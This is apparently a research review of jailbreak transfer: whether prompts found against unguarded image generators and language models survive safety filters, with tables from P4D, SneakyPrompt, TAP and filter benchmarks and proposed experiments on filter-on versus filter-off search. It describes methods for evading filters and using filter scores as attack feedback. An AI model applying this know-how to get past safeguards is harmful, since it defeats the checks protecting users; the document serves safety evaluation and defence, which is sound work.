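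Lu and colleagues demonstrated this by having an ordinary Stable Diffusion model start a picture of a concept and a model with that concept erased finish it. When the ordinary model had done only 5 of the 50 steps, the ESD-x model completed a recognisable picture of the concept in 38% of cases and ESD-u in 33%. After 10 steps, the figures were 55% and 37%. With a harsher method of erasure, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, they were only 1% after 5 steps and 3% after 10. The unfinished picture therefore isn't enough by itself to produce the concept, so the ESD models must still be able to draw it.

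There is also evidence from language models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models and collected ten answers to each. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same prompts, from a set of 10,000 harmless ones, as close neighbours. When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one was always a good guide to its success on the other. When they were less similar, it was only sometimes a good guide.

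Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, mixed with some of the imitator's own refusals. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks designed for the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The imitator was never trained on the other model's answers to harmful requests, so it could not have copied that model's reactions to them. The experiment used pairs of different models, whereas guarded and unguarded versions of one system are usually much more alike.

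Their results also suggest that a tester should check how reliably a prompt works on the unguarded version. A prompt that succeeds in nine answers out of ten should be more likely to work with the filter on than one that succeeds once. Athalye and colleagues' success in fooling a detector with high-confidence examples is consistent with this.

A jailbreak found for one model can also work on a model with different weights. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak that an automated search produced for a language model with 70 billion parameters. It also worked on a model with 125 million parameters and a different architecture. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often jailbreaks transfer this way.

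If shared parts explain why prompts still work on the guarded version, fewer should work when that version has a different text encoder or noise predictor. Chin and colleagues' negative-prompt system allows a rough check because it used Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose text encoder differs from version 1.4's. Jailbreaks for that system worked on plain Stable Diffusion far more often than jailbreaks for SLD, which shares everything with the plain model. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is weak because P4D had probably already chosen these prompts for their success on the guarded systems.

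The shared text encoder and noise predictor can explain only why prompts found without the filter still work when it is switched on. A search with the filter on uses the same two parts, so something else must put it at a disadvantage.

### Wording that the mechanism does not recognise

A safety mechanism may catch the usual ways of asking for something but miss an unusual wording with the same effect. A word list is the clearest example, since it can't catch a description that avoids the listed words. Chin and colleagues suggest that ESD's fine-tuning may likewise only separate certain words from the forbidden pictures, without making the model resistant to optimised prompts. Lu and colleagues' results for ESD-x fit this, since the model rarely drew an erased concept when they named it but often did when they searched for another input.

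A filter-off search could have an advantage over a search run against a word list because it doesn't have to avoid the listed words from the start. It may still produce strange wording that happens to avoid them. P4D's fixed-length variant, for example, usually produces gibberish whether the safety mechanism is on or off.

Prompts that beat SLD must differ from the originals in their effect on the noise estimates as well as in their wording, so unfamiliar wording is a poor explanation for their success. SLD's guidance compares noise estimates, not words, and the prompt affects it only through those estimates. Suppose a filter-off search found a prompt in completely different words that gave exactly the same estimates as the original. SLD would apply the same correction and produce the same picture, which would be harmless because Chin and colleagues used only original prompts that SLD had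 stopped. The prompt would be a perfect result for the filter-off search but would fail in the test phase.

SLD could still miss some forms of forbidden content. Its default text covers about 20 topics, from hate and theft to nudity. According to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), the direction produced by such a mixture is too imprecise to remove one concept cleanly. Weak guidance leaves the concept in the picture, and strong guidance also suppresses harmless features. A prompt might therefore produce nudity in a way that this mixed direction does little to prevent.

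To test this, a researcher could measure the size of SLD's correction for prompts that get past it and prompts that don't. If SLD fails to detect the prompts that get past it, it should correct them less. Equal corrections would be evidence against the explanation. For an external filter on the prompt, the researcher could compare the gibberish with plain paraphrases that avoid the same words. If the paraphrases got through just as often, the filter would be failing to detect the meaning, and strange wording would give no special advantage.

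### Luck and repeated tries

Any change to a prompt may get it past the mechanism, and a search makes many changes. If each altered prompt has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Inserting random tokens got past SLD-MAX for 28% of the original prompts, apparently with one altered version of each. By this formula, two versions would succeed for 49%, more than the 42% that P4D's insertion variant achieved. A set of 16 random tokens succeeded for 11%, and five sets would succeed for 45%, about the same as the fixed-length filter-off search.

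The real figures would be lower, because the tries are not independent. Some original prompts are so close to getting through that almost any change will work, while others may fail with every random change. Still, P4D had about 60 chances to save a better prompt during each search, so comparing it with a single random alteration may overstate the importance of the optimisation.

Luck may also explain why some prompts that jailbreak SLD fail on plain Stable Diffusion. A search with the filter off produces prompts with somewhat different effects, so a program that chose among them with SLD on could pick the ones that happen to work on SLD.

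Most of the jailbreaks kept working when Chin and colleagues changed the starting noise, so the luck is in finding the wording. But luck alone does not explain why the filter-off search did better, because both searches ran for the same number of steps and had the same number of chances to save a prompt. The filter-off search must have produced more promising or more varied candidates, which the harder target and the spoiled signal could explain.

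### Is "leakage" the right word?

"Leakage" would be a misleading name for prompts that pass from an unprotected development version to a public one. In machine learning, the word usually means that information about a test got into the training and made the results look better than they should. Here it would suggest that the filter-off search had information about the filter.

The search probably learned little about the filter itself. Its knowledge of the model, such as which odd combinations of tokens lead to a certain kind of picture, carries over to the guarded version. "Leakage" would be a fair description only of the step in which the program chose between prompts, and only if the filter was on at that point.

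"Obfuscation" means that a tester finds fewer faults because the mechanism is on. Obfuscation and carry-over can occur separately. If a filter-on search found 60 jailbreaks and a filter-off search found 40 that also worked with the filter on, prompts would be carrying over even though the filter-on search was working well. A mechanism could also defeat every prompt from the unguarded version and still hide weaknesses that a better filter-on search would reveal. Chin and colleagues' term, information obfuscation, fits their counts if it means only that the filter-on search missed jailbreaks. The term doesn't describe what the successful prompts had in common.

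A developer may keep an internal list of prompts that work, and that list may leak. Anyone who has it doesn't need to search, so it doesn't matter why the prompts work or whether the filter was on when the developer found them. Chin and colleagues deliberately published a dataset of prompts that had beaten all four of their guarded systems, so that other developers could test with them.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

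The simplest improvement would be to give both searches equal computing time. Chin and colleagues gave both the same number of steps, but steps take longer with SLD on, so the filter-off search could take more steps in the same time and its lead might grow. Running both searches until they stop finding new jailbreaks would be more useful. If the filter-on search caught up, SLD would only have slowed it down, and Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. A harder target or a spoiled signal would be a more likely explanation if the filter-on search stopped finding jailbreaks at a lower total, and repairing the gradient could help to show which.

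A fair control would give random changes as many tries as the optimised search, by making about 60 random alterations to each original prompt and choosing between them in the same way as P4D. If this found nearly as many jailbreaks, luck and selection would explain most of the result. The researcher should also run P4D with the safety mechanism off both when comparing noise and when choosing prompts. This would show how many jailbreaks come from the unguarded version alone and give a survival rate to put into the formula.

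A researcher could test what the prompts depend on by searching with SLD off, then trying the same prompts against SLD, a negative prompt and an external picture checker, all with the same underlying model. Similar success rates against all three would suggest that the prompts exploit the model itself. If the prompts beat SLD much more often than the other two, the likely reason would be either a weakness particular to SLD or the use of SLD during the search to choose which prompts to keep. Repeating the test with SLD also off when the prompts are chosen would show which.

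## Whether prompts carry over between differently protected image generators

A transfer study tests whether prompts that worked on one system also work, unchanged, on another. If the two systems have different safety mechanisms and many of the prompts still work, those prompts probably don't depend on a flaw in one mechanism. Several groups have published such results for image generators, but direct comparisons of searching for prompts with a mechanism off and on are rare.

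The evidence is indirect because moving a prompt between systems changes several things at once. Moving a prompt from ESD to SLD replaces one protection mechanism with another, whereas switching on a mechanism only adds one. If the two systems also use different generators, the prompt may fail because the second generator produces a different image. The prompts are also a selected group, since each had already succeeded on the first system.

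### Four guarded versions of Stable Diffusion

Chin and colleagues took the nudity jailbreaks that P4D had found for each of their four guarded systems and ran them on the other three and on plain Stable Diffusion. The table shows how many produced a forbidden picture. The numbers of jailbreaks are calculated from the published percentages, which appear to predate the human check for false alarms.

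| Variant | Found on | Jailbreaks | Worked on ESD | Worked on SLD-MAX | Worked on SLD-STRONG | Worked on negative prompt | Worked on plain Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | ESD | 196 | 100% | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% | 81.12% |
| Fixed length | SLD-MAX | 90 | 17.78% | 100% | 83.33% | 31.11% | 55.56% |
| Fixed length | SLD-STRONG | 57 | 19.30% | 71.93% | 100% | 17.54% | 47.37% |
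| Fixed length | Negative prompt | 63 | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | 100% | 90.48% |
| Insertion | ESD | 179 | 100% | 91.06% | 93.85% | 55.31% | 84.92% |
| Insertion | SLD-MAX | 86 | 32.56% | 100% | 81.40% | 30.23% | 50.00% |
| Insertion | SLD-STRONG | 48 | 25.00% | 45.83% | 100% | 20.83% | 50.00% |
| Insertion | Negative prompt | 71 | 36.62% | 61.97% | 83.10% | 100% | 84.51% |

Jailbreaks for ESD carried over best. With the fixed-length variant, 94.90% of them worked on SLD-MAX, but only 17.78% of the jailbreaks for SLD-MAX worked on ESD.

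Part of this imbalance probably comes from how many ordinary prompts each system stopped. P4D started from 361 prompts that ESD had stopped, but only 204 for SLD-MAX and 112 for SLD-STRONG, all from the same 854. Even if ESD stopped every prompt that SLD-MAX stopped, at least 157 of ESD's 361 must have produced forbidden pictures on SLD-MAX before P4D changed them. For SLD-STRONG, the minimum is 249, or 69%. Many of the jailbreaks for ESD may therefore have started from prompts that already got past SLD.

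The searches also differed, because P4D looked for ESD jailbreaks on the erased model itself and for the others with the guidance switched off. Since the two kinds of search had different targets, the table doesn't show that prompts found with a filter on carry over better than prompts found with it off. The negative-prompt system also uses a newer version of Stable Diffusion, which further complicates the comparison.

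Chin and colleagues also pooled the fixed-length jailbreaks from all four systems and removed repeats, which left 405. They found that 37.28% of these worked on every system. For the insertion variant, 31.93% of 384 worked on all four.

The pooled figure of 37.28%, or 151 prompts, depends heavily on ESD, which supplied almost half of the fixed-length prompts. Only 16 of the jailbreaks for SLD-MAX worked on ESD, 10 of those for SLD-STRONG worked on the negative prompt, and 26 of those for the negative prompt worked on ESD. So at most 52 of the 151 came from these three systems, and at least 99 came from ESD. At least half of ESD's jailbreaks worked on every system, compared with no more than a quarter of the rest.

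### Jailbreaks that fail on the unguarded version

The last column of the table matters most to a tester who works only with the mechanism off. If that tester tried the 90 fixed-length jailbreaks for SLD-MAX on plain Stable Diffusion and discarded the failures, they would lose 40 prompts that work on the guarded version. They would also lose 30 of the 57 jailbreaks for SLD-STRONG and 37 of the 196 for ESD, but only 6 of the 63 for the negative prompt.

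Random variation between pictures could explain some of these failures. With three pictures per prompt, a prompt that only sometimes produces a forbidden one can miss all three times. Suppose that every jailbreak for SLD-MAX had the same chance p of producing a forbidden picture on the plain model, and that the three pictures were independent. The published share then gives:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.5556, so p ≈ 0.24

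On SLD-MAX, about 96% of the reruns with new starting noise produced a forbidden picture. A drop from 96% to 24% is far too large to be caused by unlucky noise, so the prompts are less reliable without SLD. False alarms cannot explain the gap either, because people rejected only about 8% of the flagged pictures for this variant and system. Even if every false alarm fell among the 40 prompts, that would account for roughly 7 of them.

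Whether extra pictures would help depends on how much the prompts' success rates vary. If each prompt had a 24% chance of working per picture on the plain model, ten pictures per prompt would reveal 93% of them. If 50 prompts almost always worked there and the other 40 never did, more pictures would reveal nothing new. Chin and colleagues tried new starting noise only on the guarded systems, so either case is possible.

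The jailbreaks for SLD-MAX also did worse as SLD got weaker. With the fixed-length variant, they succeeded in 100% of cases at the maximum setting, 83% at the strong setting and 56% with SLD off. With the insertion variant, the figures were 100%, 81% and 50%. If SLD only made jailbreaking harder, more of them should have succeeded at weaker settings. The prompts therefore seem to be tuned to the setting on which they first succeeded, which would happen if SLD was on when P4D chose between candidates.

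### Running the same prompt again

A prompt can also fail on its second use even if the system hasn't changed. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) searched for prompts while various external filters were on, then reused the successful ones on the same generator with the same filter.

Every prompt worked again against two filters that read only the prompt, but filters that inspect the picture stopped some of them. Reused prompts succeeded 69.35% of the time against Stable Diffusion's own filter, about 70% and 72% against two other filters for sexual content, and 59% against a harmless test filter that blocked cats and dogs.

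The difference comes from the random noise that starts each generation, which makes the same prompt produce a different picture each time. An image filter will rate some of these pictures as more explicit than the one that got through, whereas a text filter gives the same result for the same prompt until somebody updates it. On DALL-E 2, an online service from OpenAI, every successful prompt worked again. That suggests its filter checked the prompt rather than the picture, although Yang and colleagues list its type as unknown.

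How a search chooses its prompts also affects reuse. Yang and colleagues tried three older programs that make small changes to text. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, these programs succeeded 94% to 100% of the time at first, but their prompts worked again only 27% to 39% of the time. Most of those prompts had apparently succeeded by chance on a single picture.

If a transfer study generates only one picture per prompt, some of the failures to carry over that it counts will be due to chance. Generating more pictures per prompt reduces this error. A prompt with a 69% chance of success would succeed at least once in three independent tries 97% of the time. Transfer rates are therefore not comparable between studies that generate different numbers of pictures per prompt.

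### Prompts prepared without the target system

Hsu and colleagues prepared their prompts using only a text encoder, without running the target model in either its guarded or unguarded version. They report that these prompts raised the rate of inappropriate pictures by more than 30% for most of the concept-removal methods they tested. Evidently, a search can find prompts that defeat a protection method without using any information about that method. But this test did not include a comparison with a search that used such information, which might have worked even better.

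For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts that had produced the intended risky content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They then tried prompts from this collection on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without nine defences. Without a defence, 74% of the violent prompts produced a risky picture. With each of three defences that edit the model's weights, the figure fell to between 20% and 38%. For copyrighted content, one of these three made no improvement (85%, against 83% without a defence).

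Nobody had optimised these prompts to get past a defence, so they are useful as a baseline. A quarter to a half as many violent prompts worked on the edited models as on the plain one.

In the same collection, explicit sexual prompts succeeded in 98% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 21% on PixArt, another open model, even without an added defence on either. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that developers concentrate on pornography and neglect other risks. In a transfer study, a prompt may therefore fail on a second system because of how the developers trained the generator, even if the safety mechanism would have missed it.

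In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts carry over between external filters. They fitted 200 prompts to one pair of filters and then tried them unchanged on others. The share that got past each of five other text filters ranged from 31% to 99%. The filter that let through 31% also flagged 69% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, so it was strict in general.

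Chen and colleagues also report separate searches against each of the five text filters, with success rates identical to those of the transferred prompts in all five cases. Taken at face value, this means that searching with the right filter switched on gained nothing. However, separate searches would be unlikely to agree to the nearest half a percentage point five times, and the two sets of figures may come partly from the same runs. Independent searches with published results for each prompt would make this a much stronger finding.

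### Commercial services

In early 2024, Chin and colleagues tried some of their jailbreaks on three image generators. The prompts produced forbidden pictures in 8.77% of cases on DALL-E 3, 56.14% on SDXL (a larger successor to Stable Diffusion) and 30.70% on Midjourney. These percentages are consistent with 10, 64 and 35 successes out of 114 prompts. DALL-E 3 refused some of the prompts and removed the nudity from most of the pictures it did generate.

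Chin and colleagues used insertion-variant jailbreaks that had already got past all four of their guarded systems, so ordinary P4D prompts would probably have done worse. They give no results for the original prompts on these generators, which makes it hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed. It may have contributed little for SDXL, since Zhang and colleagues later found that SDXL produced risky pictures for 71% of ordinary explicit prompts. Chin and colleagues also describe SDXL as closed, but it is an open model.

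The low figure for DALL-E 3 did not hold for other kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues report that 84% of their prompts got past its filters without adaptation. The two figures don't show that DALL-E 3 became less safe, because the prompts and scoring were different. Chen and colleagues counted prompts that got past the filters, and separately measured how closely the pictures matched the original request.

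Newer services have similar weaknesses. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, report success rates of 49% to 74% on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen for five styles of prompt. Within each style, success rates on the four services differed by less than 10 percentage points. They used various prompts of each style, so their results don't show that the same prompt works on all four services.

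Outsiders cannot switch off a closed service's safety mechanisms, so when a prompt fails, they often can't tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, or the generator never learned to draw the content. *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes a similar approach with a more recent closed model, testing OpenAI's GPT-image-2 with prompts built entirely on public stand-in models.

### From transfer rates to survival rates

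A developer can reasonably use jailbreaks from other systems to test a new mechanism, since many of them carry over. Transfer rates are much less useful for deciding whether to search for jailbreaks with the mechanism off. That decision depends partly on the survival rate, which is the share of prompts found with the mechanism off that still work when it is on. Chin and colleagues' table instead starts with prompts that work on the guarded version and reports what share also work on the unguarded one.

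The published P4D results don't establish what share of the prompts that work on plain Stable Diffusion also beat SLD-MAX. P4D's fixed-length variant produced one final prompt for SLD-MAX from each of 204 original prompts. Of these, 90 beat SLD-MAX, and 50 of the 90 also worked on plain Stable Diffusion. Chin and colleagues do not report how many of the other 114 worked on the plain model. If none did, the share is 50 out of 50, or 100%. If all did, it is 50 out of 164, or 30%. Generating three pictures for each of those 114 prompts on plain Stable Diffusion, 342 in all, would have settled the figure.

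## Language-model jailbreaks found without filters and then tested against them

Survival rates are easier to measure for language models than for image generators, because a language model's filter is usually a separate program. Researchers can find prompts that work on the model alone, run those prompts and the model's answers through a filter, and count how many get past it. Xin and colleagues did this with ten published jailbreak methods, and the best filters stopped nearly all the attempts. Their results are the main evidence that a jailbreak found with the filter off may not work with it on.

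The models in these tests kept their trained refusals throughout, so a filter-off search here means one run without an external filter.

### How Xin and colleagues measured success

Xin and colleagues merged five existing collections of harmful requests and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless counterpart to a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is a question about how bomb technology has evolved.

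The researchers ran the jailbreak methods on five small open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful. They then applied six filters. LlamaGuard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard are models fine-tuned to classify text, and OpenAI's moderation service is an online classifier. The researchers also used o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, as a filter by asking it whether a text was harmful. GradSafe looks for patterns in a language model's gradients that indicate a harmful prompt. It can check only prompts, while the other five filters can also check answers.

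The paper reports three measures, all as shares of the harmful requests:

- attack success rate: the judge rates the model's answer as harmful, whatever a filter would do
- detection rate: the filter flags the text, with separate figures for prompts and answers
- pass rate: the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer

The pass rate includes failed jailbreaks, so a high rate does not mean that many worked. A model's refusal is harmless, so a filter that missed the prompt will usually let the refusal through. The AutoDAN method succeeded against Llama 2 for only 17% of requests, but its pass rate with OpenAI's filter was 57%. At least 40 of those 57 percentage points must be failed attacks.

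For the same reason, one of the paper's conclusions is doubtful. Xin and colleagues infer from higher pass rates that successful jailbreaks of the two Llama models tend to be stealthier. But these models also refuse more often, which would raise the pass rate even if the successful jailbreaks were no stealthier than others.

The share of requests that get a harmful answer past the filter is at most the smaller of the attack success rate and the pass rate, and at least their sum minus 100%. These limits are far apart for Llama 2 but close together for a model with an attack success rate near 100%.

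### Mistral-7B with and without filters

Mistral-7B, one of the open models, is such a case. Without a filter, one method succeeded for 99% of requests. The paper calls this method "Adaptive" because it adjusts to the model under attack, but the method did not account for the filters. Five of the six filters caught all of its attempts, and the sixth, GradSafe, let 22% through. By the limits above, between 21% and 22% of requests got a harmful answer past GradSafe.

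The average pass rate for this method was 4%, but the rate was 0% with five filters and 22% with the sixth, and developers would not pick a filter at random. This was the lowest average among the nine methods Xin and colleagues tried on Mistral-7B. The others ranged from 15% to 32%, although some of those averages are unreliable because the table contains impossible entries. For ReNeLLM, for example, the table lists InjecGuard as flagging 97% of the answers but 86% of attempts as passing.

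Another analysis in the paper avoids the problem of failed attacks by counting them separately from successful ones. It covers only filtering of the prompt, so a filter that also read the answers could stop more attacks. The middle columns below give survival rates calculated from those counts. The last two columns show how each filter handled ordinary requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | Survival rate, 99% method | Survival rate, TAP | Survival rate, ReNeLLM | Plain harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
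|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0% | 29% | 62% | 23% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 0% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 73% | 20% | 53% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 28% | 11% | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| o3 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 14% |

(GradSafe's 28% for the 99% method differs from the 22% in the main results, and the paper does not explain why.)

Whether a jailbreak prompt survives a filter depends heavily on both the filter and the method that found the prompt, so a single survival rate for language-model jailbreaks would mean very little. GradSafe stopped most of TAP's successful prompts but almost none of ReNeLLM's, and InjecGuard did the reverse.

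The jailbreak wording may have done little to help some prompts get past the filters. OpenAI's filter missed 29% of TAP's successful prompts, but it also missed 23% of the plain harmful requests. In other cases, the jailbreak's unfamiliar wording made a request easier to catch. InjecGuard missed more than half of the plain requests but none of the prompts from the 99% method.

### What the filters cost

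PromptGuard blocked nearly every jailbreak, but this result is useless because it also blocked every harmless request. Xin and colleagues added its "jailbreak" and "injection" scores and flagged any text with a total above 0.99, so a different setting might have given a more useful result.

o3 was the most effective of the remaining filters. On Mistral-7B its pass rate was 5% or less for all nine methods, but it blocked 14% of the harmless requests and took about 250 times as long per request as LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard blocked only 6% of the harmless requests and was the most accurate filter on ordinary requests.

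These error rates are probably higher than a developer would see in everyday use, because the harmless requests were on the same topics as the harmful ones, and most people don't ask a chatbot about the history of bombs. But historians and journalists have legitimate reasons to ask such questions, and a filter that blocks one in seven of them would annoy these users.

A similar trade-off exists in systems where a language model controls a robot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that without a filter, 47.74% of malicious instructions caused the intended harm in a simulator. Every filter reduced this rate substantially, but one also blocked 91% of the safe instructions.

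LlamaGuard did less well in another test with ready-made prompts. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), the filter blocked 81.64% of plain unsafe prompts but only 57.48% of jailbreak prompts. Some of the jailbreak prompts that got through may still have failed to jailbreak the model, but the lower figure suggests that Xin and colleagues' results for LlamaGuard would not hold for every collection of jailbreaks.

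### Searching with the filter included

Xin and colleagues also ran what they describe as a preliminary comparison of filter-off and filter-on search, using one method (TAP), one target model (Mistral-7B) and one filter (OpenAI's moderation service). TAP uses one language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly and another to score the answers. The filter-off search stopped when the scoring model gave an answer the top score, while the filter-on search also required the answer to pass the filter.

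| | Filter-off search | Filter-on search |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the filter on | 28.4% | 88.3% |
| Average rounds of rewriting | 2.03 | 3.42 |

With no filter, TAP succeeded for 97.6% of requests. About 29% of the jailbreaks found with the filter off therefore still worked against the filter, which matches the rate in the separate analysis. Searching with the filter on gave a success rate 60 percentage points higher than testing those filter-off jailbreaks against it. Among Chin and colleagues' image generators, the largest difference was 16 points, in favor of searching with the filter off.

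The comparison favours the filter-on search in one respect, because the filter-off search stopped at its first success, while the filter-on search could continue until it found a prompt that also passed the filter. A tester could instead collect several successful prompts per request with the filter off, then try them all against the filter.

The tester would need roughly seven successful prompts per request to match the filter-on result, if each had an independent 29% chance of getting past the filter. At about two rounds each, that would take 14 rounds, compared with 3.4 for the filter-on search. Prompts for the same request probably tend to fail together, so the real number would be higher. The extra rounds therefore don't seem to fully explain the advantage of including the filter.

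Larger studies also show that filters do much worse when the attacker takes them into account. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence and tested against it. The original reports on most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, which its developers had trained to resist manipulation, failed 2% of the time under a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the time under an adaptive one.

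Four of the 12 defences were stand-alone filters. Nasr and colleagues tested these on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail. The search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.

Xin and colleagues had found that PromptGuard, one of the three, stopped nearly every jailbreak but also every harmless request. The two teams gave it different tasks and may have used different versions, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer who knew only that few ready-made jailbreaks got past it could not have predicted the later failure.

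*The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't isolate the effect of including a defence in the search. Most of its comparisons pit an adaptive attack against a weaker or ready-made one, so both the effort and the attacker's knowledge of the defence changed. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable between defences.

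Tests against a defence called MELON partly separate the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of searching hard. MELON relies on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. A strong general search got past it 76% of the time without any explicit knowledge of the defence, and full knowledge raised the success rate to 95%.

A search can still succeed less often when it includes a filter. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker an empty answer whenever one of three input filters flagged a prompt. The share of requests that succeeded fell by 14 to 19 percentage points, from 64.5% to about 50% for an ordinary search and from 77.5% to about 60% for one that learned from its attempts.

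### Why the filter helps one kind of search and hinders another

The safety mechanism has more in common with the model in the image experiments than in the language experiments. SLD uses the image generator's own noise predictor. LlamaGuard has its own weights, so there is no particular reason to expect a prompt that search has tuned to Mistral-7B to get past it.

Some language-model defences are closer to SLD in this respect. Nasr and colleagues tested several that only add instructions to the model's prompt, and saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without them. Prompts found with the filter off should still work against these defences more often than against a separate classifier, although Nasr and colleagues did not measure this directly.

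A filter that is separate from the model can still fail under repeated attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a separate LlamaGuard filter with a defence that asks the model to check the request as part of writing its answer. Both protected the same small model, Gemma-2-9B, and the attacker had 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The separate filter stopped 95.6% of attempts and the self-check stopped 99.8%, but the filter failed at least once for 10 requests and the self-check for 12.

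The self-check stopped more attempts but failed for at least as many requests, because its failures were less concentrated on the same requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that this defence produces a new safety verdict on each attempt, so an attacker can keep trying until the verdict is wrong. They recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The result also means that testers who try each request only once can greatly underestimate the eventual failure rate.

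It also matters whether the mechanism examines the answer or steers the model towards a different one. A filter that examines answers looks for the same harmful content that makes a jailbreak succeed, so a fuller and more explicit answer gives the filter more to detect. LlamaGuard flagged 99% of Mistral-7B's answers to the 99% method. Guidance in an image generator steers the image without detecting anything, so a prompt can succeed if it pushes towards the forbidden concept more strongly than the guidance pushes away.

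A filter that reads only the prompt is easier to evade without weakening the answer, because a rewritten request can look harmless and still make sense to the model. ReNeLLM's 98% survival rate against GradSafe is the clearest example. Xin and colleagues suggest that attacks that evade filters succeed less often as a result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that prompts which evaded a classifier better did not reduce the quality of the model's work any further. These findings are compatible, since a prompt can work less often without making the answers worse when it does work.

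The remaining difference is the information each search gets. P4D follows gradients, and guidance may have given it a harder target. TAP and the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against filters don't need gradients from the filter. They try a prompt and use the result to write the next one, so even a yes or no from the filter is useful. TAP also kept its judge, which could apparently still score an answer that the filter had rejected.

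An outside attacker usually gets less information than this, and often can't tell a refusal from a blocked answer. Hu and colleagues' attacker received only an empty answer when a prompt was flagged. A filter made its search less successful but didn't stop it.

A jailbreak search sometimes has to target the defence as well as the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that evading a detector that reads a language model's internal activity required a search against both the detector and the model's refusals.

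These differences suggest that filter-on search should do better against an independent filter that returns a clear verdict, while filter-off search should do better against a mechanism that shares the model's parts and disrupts the search. This is a hypothesis, because the published comparisons differ in all these respects at once. A researcher could test part of it by adding an external picture checker to an image generator and running P4D with the checker on and off. If filter-on search did better, that would mean the type of mechanism matters more than whether the system produces pictures or text.

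### What a full comparison would need

Xin and colleagues' TAP experiment directly compares the filter-on and filter-off settings, but it is very small. As of October 2026, no larger comparison of this kind appears to have been published for language models. Hu and colleagues ran searches with and without filters but did not report testing the prompts found without filters against the filters.

By the yield formula, their figures imply that the filter-off searches would have matched the filter-on ones only if between 71% and 81% of their successful prompts had got past the filters. In Xin and colleagues' test, LlamaGuard let through only 12% of the successful prompts from TAP and from ReNeLLM. Those prompts came from different methods and a different model, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the filter-off searches were unlikely to do better than the filter-on ones.

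A better experiment would search once with the filter on and once with it off, using the same requests, model, search method and number of attempts. The filter-off search should continue after its first success and keep every prompt that works. Researchers would then test each of those prompts several times with the filter on, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Publishing the outcome for each request would show whether the two searches succeed on different requests.

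The researchers should also vary the feedback that the filter-on search gets from the filter. This could be the same message for every failure, a clear yes or no, or a confidence score. If the filter-on search beat the filter-off search only when it had the score, the method would be of little use to outsiders attacking a closed service, but a developer could still use it.

Each filter should have a fixed limit on how many harmless requests it may block. Otherwise, a filter like PromptGuard could stop every jailbreak by rejecting all requests. The filters tested should include some that check only prompts and some that also check answers, since prompts found with the filter off are likely to get past the two kinds at different rates.

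A combined search would also be worth testing. It could start with the filter off, when successful prompts are easier to find, then turn the filter on and continue from the prompts that nearly pass it. With TAP, the filter-off stage took about two rounds per request, so it would make the search only slightly longer. If the combined search found more jailbreaks than a filter-on search with the same number of attempts, switching the filter off would be useful even where few prompts pass the filter unchanged.

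## What developers and government testers report about unprotected versions

Some government testers already work in roughly this order, starting with an unprotected language model and adding protections later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave two government institutes versions of its Claude models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

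### What the institutes received and found

The institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's external filters against jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic, testers could first develop attacks on "base models" and then refine them against increasingly strong defences. They could see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they knew how close each attempt came to getting through. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and its detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests.

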